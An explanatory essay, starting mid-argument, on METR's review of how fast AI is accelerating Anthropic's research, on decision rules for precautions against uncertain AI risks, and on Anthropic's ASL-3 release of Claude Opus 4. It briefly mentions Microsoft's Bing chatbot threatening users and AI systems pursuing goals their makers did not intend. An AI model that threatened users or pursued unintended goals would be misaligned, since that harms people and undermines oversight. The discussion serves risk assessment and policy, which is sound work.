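Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers the 48% chance that the true figure exceeded two. If the company saw a 60% chance that the true figure was below 1.97, instead of the bell curve's 50%, the chance of exceeding two would fall to about 38%, which is still much too high to support "not yet".

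The wording mattered because two was also Anthropic's own threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both findings can hold because an early warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the risk becomes high.

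### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a much larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

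METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate.

The main published evidence is the company's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the usual pace of progress. The estimate also draws on unreleased models, which make that account hard to maintain.

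The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offered two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4 estimate.

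A steeper graph also does not show why progress sped up. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, records that in April the company had already found an upward bend of 1.86 to 4.3 times and attributed it to advances by human researchers. METR agreed that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

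In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. One way to reach that figure is to attribute to AI 80% of the 0.9 increase in METR's figure of 1.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on how one interprets the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. That view is reasonable if overall progress has to double and AI is plausibly the main reason, but if AI's own contribution has to double the pace, 1.7 times falls short. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

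METR's result surprised many forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded by making their forecasts earlier, and now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. A surprise this large should also make people check the measurement more carefully, particularly when it can come out anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusions, so it is unclear how much of the surprise was due to the model.

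### What the redactions hid

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

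Anthropic redacted nothing from two earlier reviews, the May review and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms of both look worse than the November review's, since Anthropic could have vetoed either one altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November team saw far more, including far more that Anthropic wanted to keep from its competitors.

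Outsiders can partly check the threshold's first condition, because they can examine the published index, argue about its starting date and compare it with other developers' results. They have almost no way to check the second because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is behind most of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

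The redactions are not a sign that the hidden text is alarming, because a company would want to hide a good research method from competitors whether it had sped up the company's work threefold or hardly at all. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. If the evidence had been published, readers might still have argued about the same points as METR.

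### From eight times the code to the pace of progress

In mid-2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out from public information how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done. Kwa began with the eightfold rise in code and a standard economic model, in which research depends on code and on everything else researchers do:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and AI doesn't help with their other work, producing eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

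The rise in research output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it mostly can't, researchers with plenty of code would move their time to whatever was holding them up. For code to still rise eightfold, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast per hour, and research output rises 2.75 times. If extra code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only make coding 4.2 times as fast per hour, and research output rises 3.07 times.

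The line count is a weaker point. Developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as much code for their tasks when they could use AI, according to a very rough central estimate. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. With that lower figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives a gain of between 1.84 and 2.08. Staff may also be writing programs that nobody would have thought worth writing before. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a team with more code can test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

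Kwa estimated a labour gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa cited a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the speed-up in research and development is the labour gain raised to the power 0.55, if computing power stays the same. By this formula, a labour gain of 2.5 times speeds up research by about 1.66 times, and doubling the pace takes a gain of about 3.5 times. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

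Cotra thinks it takes much more. On her assumptions, researchers' labour would have to become four to nine times as effective to double overall progress. This is because better methods are only one source of progress (larger training runs are another) and testing them takes computing power as well as labour. Sustaining the faster pace requires an even larger gain as the easier ideas run out, so she puts the gain needed today at very roughly ten times.

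If we put Kwa's 2.5 into Cotra's simpler calculation, before allowing for ideas running out, overall progress is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is for the spring and METR's covers the year to October, so some of the gap may be real growth in what AI contributes. Kwa also left out help with work other than coding. If these differences don't explain the gap, either progress has sped up less than METR's central estimate or one of these formulas is wrong. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which would fit Cotra's figure, but people have been poor judges of how much AI helps them.

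### Which statements conflict

Most of these statements answer different questions:

| Source | What it describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Kwa, mid-2026 | Research output per person, from help with coding alone | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic, August, in public | Speed of its research, compared with having no AI | Less than 2 times |
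| Anthropic, August, in private | The same | Just below 2 times, and plausibly more |
| METR, November | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | The part of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | 1.7 times |

METR's finding is not a direct test of Anthropic's public statement in August, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times its old level and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be about 1.18 times the old level. The work would then be about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it (1.9 ÷ 1.18), so "not yet twice as fast" could be true even though the pace had nearly doubled.

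The public and private versions of the August report are harder to reconcile, because the same company wrote both at the same time about the same quantity. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible we do exceed this factor" express different levels of confidence, and only METR and others who read the private version could see the difference.

### What would narrow the question

Outside tests of Anthropic's internal models would help to show whether 1.4 or 1.9 is nearer the truth, but the tasks would have to be hard, and new enough that no developer had prepared for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

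A company could separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets by tracking how much computing it needs to train a model to a fixed score. METR recommended in May that Anthropic report measures of this kind. If the computing needed began to fall much faster while staff numbers and computing for experiments grew as before, AI would be the most likely explanation.

Experiments could test how AI affects researchers' work, although METR has found many developers unwilling to work without it. A company could avoid this problem by letting everyone keep their present tools and choosing at random which teams get a new internal model first. Comparing those teams with the ones that waited would measure the effect of the new model, but not the total effect of AI. Kwa's estimate would also improve if Anthropic published how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code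 they use.

A second group of outsiders could read what METR read. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If two teams reached the same view separately, the public would have better grounds for trusting it, though both teams would still depend on the company's records.

Anthropic's next few models should provide some of the answer. If the rise since October 2025 was mostly a one-off jump, improvement should slow towards the old rate. If AI is driving the rise, improvement should continue at the new rate or faster, provided that the company does not deliberately slow down. METR could make this a fair test by choosing the index, the starting date and the models to include before it sees the scores.

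## When should a small probability of a dangerous capability change what we do?

Anthropic may learn from its next few models how much AI is speeding up its research, but it has to choose its safeguards before then. Developers face the same problem whenever they cannot rule out that a new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They can act before settling the question, because a precaution can be worth taking even if the model probably lacks the capability, just as it is sensible to insure a house that will probably never burn down.

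### The threshold for action

Suppose a developer could add a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and let L be the average loss if it does and there is no filter. L is an average because a model can have the capability without anyone using it for harm. If there is a 5% chance that someone would, and the disaster would cause a loss of 10,000, then L is 500. The unit can be a million dollars or anything else, as long as it is the same throughout. Let C be the cost of the filter, and r the fraction of the loss that it would prevent.

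Without the filter, the expected loss is pL. With it, the developer pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The filter is worth having if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

If the filter costs 1, L is 500 and the filter averts 40% of the loss, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%.

A good test that finds nothing may not bring the probability of a dangerous capability below a threshold as low as 0.5%. Suppose a developer starts at 20% and runs a test that has a 90% chance of detecting the capability if it is present. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.4%. Getting down to 0.5% would take a test with about a 98% chance of detection.

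C has to include the benefits people lose because of the precaution. A filter on biology questions will also turn away some medical researchers. If the filter costs 1 to run and the lost research is worth 4, C is 5 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Developers can easily overlook the lost research because they don't have to pay for it when a drug arrives a year late.

They can also overestimate r. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model without a filter, anyone with bad intentions can use that one instead. If r falls from 0.4 to 0.04 as a result, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%, although the model is no less dangerous.

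The rule treats a loss of 500 as 500 times as bad as a loss of 1. Someone who could not recover from the larger loss should give it more weight than that, which is why people buy insurance that costs more than the average payout.

### When the probability is a range

Suppose the developer's advisers put p anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The threshold of 0.5% falls inside that range, so the advisers disagree about whether the filter is worth having:

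| Probability of the capability | Expected loss averted | Gain after paying for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 9 |

Wrongly leaving out the filter is worse than wrongly adding it. Adding it when the right figure is 0.1% wastes 0.8, while leaving it out when the right figure is 5% forgoes a gain of 9. If the developer thinks one of those two figures must be right, the filter is worth having if there is more than about an 8% chance that the right figure is 5%.

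This reasoning gives a lot of influence to whoever gives the highest estimate, so the developer should ask what the 5% is based on. If it comes from one adviser who cannot explain it, even giving it a weight of 8% may be too much.

A cheaper precaution may avoid some of the dispute. Suppose a weaker filter costs 0.1 and averts 20% of the loss. Its threshold is a probability of 0.1%, so even the most sceptical adviser has no reason to object. Moving from the weak filter to the strong one costs another 0.9 and averts another 20% of the loss, which is worthwhile only above 0.9%. At a probability of 0.6%, a developer who compared the strong filter only with having no filter would choose the strong one, even though the weak one would be better.

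### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people doubt that anyone can put useful numbers on the risks of a new technology. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thought people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a changed world would work.

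The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, and the fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander was not sure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he answered three possible versions, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

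Cowen might mean that new things hardly ever kill everyone, so we should start from a very low probability. But people can choose their comparison to suit their conclusion. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture began has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which suggests a risk near 100%.

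Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But if we listed a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which was to kill us, that would not make the danger 1%, because we could halve the figure just by thinking of another hundred.

The last version is that we should treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" the new coronavirus spread between people, made before anyone had done the studies.

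These replies show that ignorance does not justify a low probability, but they do not show what the probability should be. Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. This rule cannot work for every statement, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" cannot all have a probability of 50%. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, and Alexander criticizes counting scenarios for the same reason.

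Cowen also made an argument that does not depend on the probability being low. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and answered that staying on the ground is not an option. The stable world Americans are used to is ending anyway, he argued, and a country that holds back may get the upheaval without the benefits. He also doubted that countries would cooperate, and did not want China to lead in AI.

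In terms of the rule, this is a claim that C is large and r is small. If holding back means giving up 20 and averts only a tenth of a loss of 500, the threshold is 40%, and someone who puts the risk at 33% should go ahead. The argument is coherent, but it relies on Cowen's prediction that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms, and he says nobody can make long-term forecasts of that kind.

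### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower objection. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that governments should not act on existing estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

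They look for something that could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which they have never seen hit Earth, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would escape human control.

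That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 0.5% would be justified by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'.

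Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions cannot show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. She is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and each error barely affects her score. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she has the worse Brier score, and about a hundred million with a score that penalises overconfidence more heavily.

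The example shows that we can learn little from an ordinary record about skill with rare events. But we could detect this kind of exaggeration, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could. Suppose we asked the forecaster only about rare events, and she gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated ones whose true probability was one in 10,000. There would be a 97% chance that none of them happened, compared with only 5% if her figures were right. The difficulty is finding 300 events that resemble losing control of AI.

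They also make a political argument. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 3%" is a poor one, especially for people harmed by the limits, such as users of a free model that the government wants to restrict.

Their objection is weaker when the question is whether a particular model has a dangerous capability. They think forecasts of AI's abilities can be useful to governments, and researchers can test a model, then repeat and improve the test. There is much less evidence on whether the capability would lead to a catastrophe. In the developer's calculation, tests can help estimate p, but L includes a guess of a 5% chance that someone would use the capability to cause a disaster, and testing the model cannot check that guess.

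### Resilience, and policies that help either way

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, whichever model or attacker causes the harm.

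They gave examples a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, which would also stop an attacker who had never used AI. Hospitals and power grids could get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. They argue that restricting AI models would gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best. In terms of the rule, they think that r is small for restrictions, and that C is large because governments would need ever more control over research to keep a restriction working.

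If DNA screening prevents enough ordinary crime to pay for itself, its net cost is zero or less, and under the rule it is worth doing at any probability of a dangerous AI capability. Screening also weakens the case for other measures. If it reduced L from 500 to 300, the threshold for the developer's filter would rise from 0.5% to 0.83%.

But resilience takes time and needs many organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in it, and that attackers had the advantage for a time when internet worms first appeared. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. A developer also has to base its decision about the filter on the defences that exist at release.

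Fist, Khan and colleagues take the danger more seriously but propose similar policies in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think automated AI research may carry severe risks but are not certain that slowing it down would do more good than harm. They look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be unlikely. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's centre for testing AI. If we assume that spending $84 million would avert 1% of a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth the money in any year when the probability of such a loss was above 0.84%.

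### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replied that governments often act on risks they cannot measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He also thought that if the state could never limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject, it would have to repeal a great many existing laws.

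Tokson thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by breaking it into three parts. These are how likely it is that someone will build AI far more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will then wipe us out. Each part has some precedent. For example, machines already beat people at chess, AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and humans have driven other species to extinction. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall risk, as long as people estimate each one assuming the earlier steps have happened.

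This helps people see where they disagree, but it does not make the answer precise. If each of the three probabilities could range from 10% to 90%, their product could range from 0.1% to 73%.

When the numbers are this uncertain, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A developer following maximin would add the filter, because the worst outcome without it is a disaster with nothing to stop it. But they would also add it if the chance of a disaster were one in a billion, because maximin ignores probability. And if the worst outcome is equally bad whatever the developer does, maximin doesn't help them choose.

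In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at Metaculus argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to ask for probabilities, though it does not solve the problem of rare events.

Cotra (2026) worries about catastrophic risks from AI but has some sympathy for the sceptics. In *Science and speculation*, she compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they would help it reach the truth. Similarly strict rules about evidence make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, probably some eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. But the rules also help people with different starting beliefs to agree. She thinks that if governments loosened them, the result would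 more likely be vaccine bans than careful AI regulation.

Even so, she thinks there is a serious chance that these rules will get us killed, because AI is changing much faster than scientists can study it. She hopes researchers can reach a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time, partly because each new model gives them more to study.

Her worry about vaccines also applies to the threshold rule. An official who opposed vaccines could claim a 1% chance of a huge hidden harm, and the formula would support a ban. The formula gives the same result whether the 1% is invented or well-founded, so other people need to be able to examine the evidence for the number before a government acts on it.

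### Pascal's mugging

In extreme cases, the rule can leave anyone open to extortion. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use secret powers to destroy property worth a quadrillion dollars. You put the chance that he can do this at one in a trillion. Refusing then has an expected cost of $1,000, so under the rule you should pay. If you lower your probability, he can always threaten a bigger loss.

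Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning among people who include all the lives that might ever exist in the loss from extinction. L then becomes so large that preventing extinction takes priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction is.

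We could cap L, but then any harm beyond the cap counts for nothing. We could also treat a claim as less believable the bigger it gets. If a threat ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be real, the stranger gains nothing by making the threat bigger. We can also question r. You have no evidence that paying would prevent the disaster rather than cause it, so the $10 may not reduce the risk at all.

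A developer who adds a filter because of a 2.4% probability is in a different position, because the figure comes from a test that others can repeat and there are ordinary reasons to think a filter would help. People routinely take precautions against risks of this size.

In harder cases, it helps to reduce L to the scale of something that has happened, such as a severe pandemic, and check whether the precaution still passes. If it does, the case for the precaution does not depend on astronomical numbers. If it passes only when L includes trillions of future lives, a tiny error in p could change the answer, and nobody can estimate p that accurately.

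### Can precaution forbid everything?

Many governments have a rule for uncertain dangers called the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes examples of both. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with a risky activity.

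Sunstein, a law professor, objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries risks. If a developer must prove that its model is safe before releasing it, by the same standard a regulator must prove that delaying it is safe. Patients might die waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find. The principle would then forbid both releasing the model and holding it back.

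Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they pay more attention to dangers they can easily think of. They also tend to trust nature more than new technology. A disaster caused by a chatbot is easy to picture, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a model had been released sooner.

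He accepts some precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, describes his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for dangers that nobody can assign a probability to, and argues that the principle would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to rescue the precautionary principle. According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel thinks a usable version must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution to take. It must also be consistent, meaning it can't recommend both for and against the same precaution, and efficient, meaning it prefers cheaper precautions to more expensive ones.

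Suppose a government adopts the rule "if scientists can describe a plausible way for something to kill thousands of people, stop it", and uses it to ban AI models that are good at biology. If scientists can also describe a plausible way for the ban to kill thousands, for example by delaying a vaccine, the rule requires stopping the ban too, so the ban fails Steel's test of consistency. A filter that blocks only the most dangerous questions might pass the test, if nobody can describe a plausible way for it to kill thousands.

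This answers the charge that precaution must forbid everything, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". If weak evidence is enough, an opponent can probably think of some way the filter could kill thousands too. If strong evidence is required, the rule will not apply to new dangers, which it is meant to address.

People also disagree about whether a precautionary rule should ever overrule a comparison of costs and benefits. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* lists Steel among those whose versions of the rule can do so, and raises problems for that approach. The threshold formula doesn't need a separate consistency test because C includes the deaths that a ban might cause, though someone has to estimate them.

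### Belief and plausibility

A single probability may not show how little someone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen one face with a star and two blank faces, but the other three are hidden.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, based on the faces you have seen. You know that only one of the six faces has a star, so your degree of belief is 1/6. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from those hidden faces, and all three figures would become the same if you could see them.

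Lohn writes this as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and would then be claiming to know everything relevant. Or the expert might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, where the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is still one to three, but almost everything is unknown.

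Both experts' answers lead to the same decision under the threshold rule, because the rule uses only the 25% figure. But the second expert's figure could easily change. If research turned 0.01 of that ignorance into evidence against a catastrophe, the probability would fall from 25% to about 7%. A government that hears the second answer therefore has more reason to pay for research and to choose precautions it can reverse.

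Belief and plausibility can also show when a decision does not depend on what is hidden. Suppose that rolling a star would cost you 500, and someone offers to insure you in full. At a price of 50, the threshold is 10%, and the insurance is worth buying because the chance of a star is at least 1/6. At 400, the threshold is 80%, and the insurance is not worth buying because the chance is at most 4/6. At 200, the threshold is 40%, and the right choice depends on the hidden faces. You could rely on your estimate of 1/3 and refuse, but it would be better to look at another face first if you can.

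Many decisions about catastrophic risks from AI are like the offer at 200. There is little direct evidence that a catastrophe will happen and little that rules it out, so belief is close to zero and plausibility is close to one. People can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Those who want proof of danger before acting are in effect comparing the threshold with belief, so they will nearly always wait, while supporters of the strong precautionary principle compare it with plausibility and will nearly always act.

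Lohn acknowledges that these numbers are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that different ways of combining experts' judgments can give very different results. He imagines one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If they put the remaining 85% and 80% on there being no catastrophe, one standard method gives a combined plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. If the remainder is ignorance, both methods give 100%. Whichever method is used, he advises officials who ask experts for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for the danger and how strong it is against.

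### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make these decisions while AI is improving quickly and evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Developers have faced the dilemma too. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

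Early action costs more if a measure is hard to undo. If the developer's filter costs 1 a year but a law would keep it in place for ten years after everyone agreed it was useless, the total cost could be closer to 10, and the threshold for acting closer to 5% than 0.5%. An expiry date would make the decision easier to reverse.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn governments against waiting for strong evidence before acting. They argue that governments may never get that evidence, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation.

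That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but it does not show that the people calling for it today are wrong. Casper and colleagues make a better argument, which is that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the method behind the rule of three, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

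Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce the second kind of rule at once, because such rules impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, and found in February 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

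One of the articles Casper and colleagues criticized was written in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan. It argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found its proposals too vague to act on, and complained that it did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies.

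By July 2025, Bommasani's group had moved much closer to its critics. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. It acknowledged that companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction on tobacco and fossil fuels. It also disclosed its members' ties to companies.

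The two groups now agree on most of what governments should do first and differ more in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants policy to focus on the risk that AI adds to existing technology, such as search engines, while Casper and colleagues stress that some harms will be hard to measure until they happen. Reporting rules help with both problems but prevent little harm themselves. If a dangerous model is already close to release, a government may have to decide before the reports arrive whether to restrict it or accept the risk.

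In that case, Bommasani's group is right that a costly policy needs better support than a cheap one, but the size of the possible loss also matters. A restriction that costs 50 and prevents 40% of a loss of 500 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. If the loss is 50,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

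## What have AI developers done when they could not rule a capability out?

When tests cannot rule out that a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the decision to add safeguards depends on what the developer has to prove.

A developer can require proof of danger, adding strong safeguards only once tests show that the model has the capability, or proof of safety, adding them unless tests rule the capability out. If proof of danger means a probability above 95% and proof of safety means one below 5%, a model with a 30% chance of having the capability gets strong safeguards only from a developer that requires proof of safety. Even the 5% limit would be too lax in the earlier example of a biology filter, which was worth having at any probability above 0.5%.

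The burden of proof also affects how hard a company tries to find out what its model can do. If the company adds safeguards only after finding proof of danger, careless testing saves it money, because a poor test finds nothing and the company can skip the safeguards. Careless testing doesn't help if the company has to rule the danger out first, because a poor test can't do that.

In 2025 Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to strengthen its protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was, in its words, "sufficiently far below" one.

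### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic started preparing its stronger ASL-3 protections before it had a model that might need them. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold not to need them, but expected later models to come close. It decided to put the protections on its next top model whether or not it had shown they were necessary, partly to get practice at running them.

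That model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the harmless tasks Anthropic uses as stand-ins for weapons work. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

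One of the tests shows how the burden of proof separated the two models. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives the scores:

| Participants' help | Average score | Compared with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 25% | 1 |
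| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |
| Level that Anthropic associated with ASL-3 | 70% | 2.8 times |

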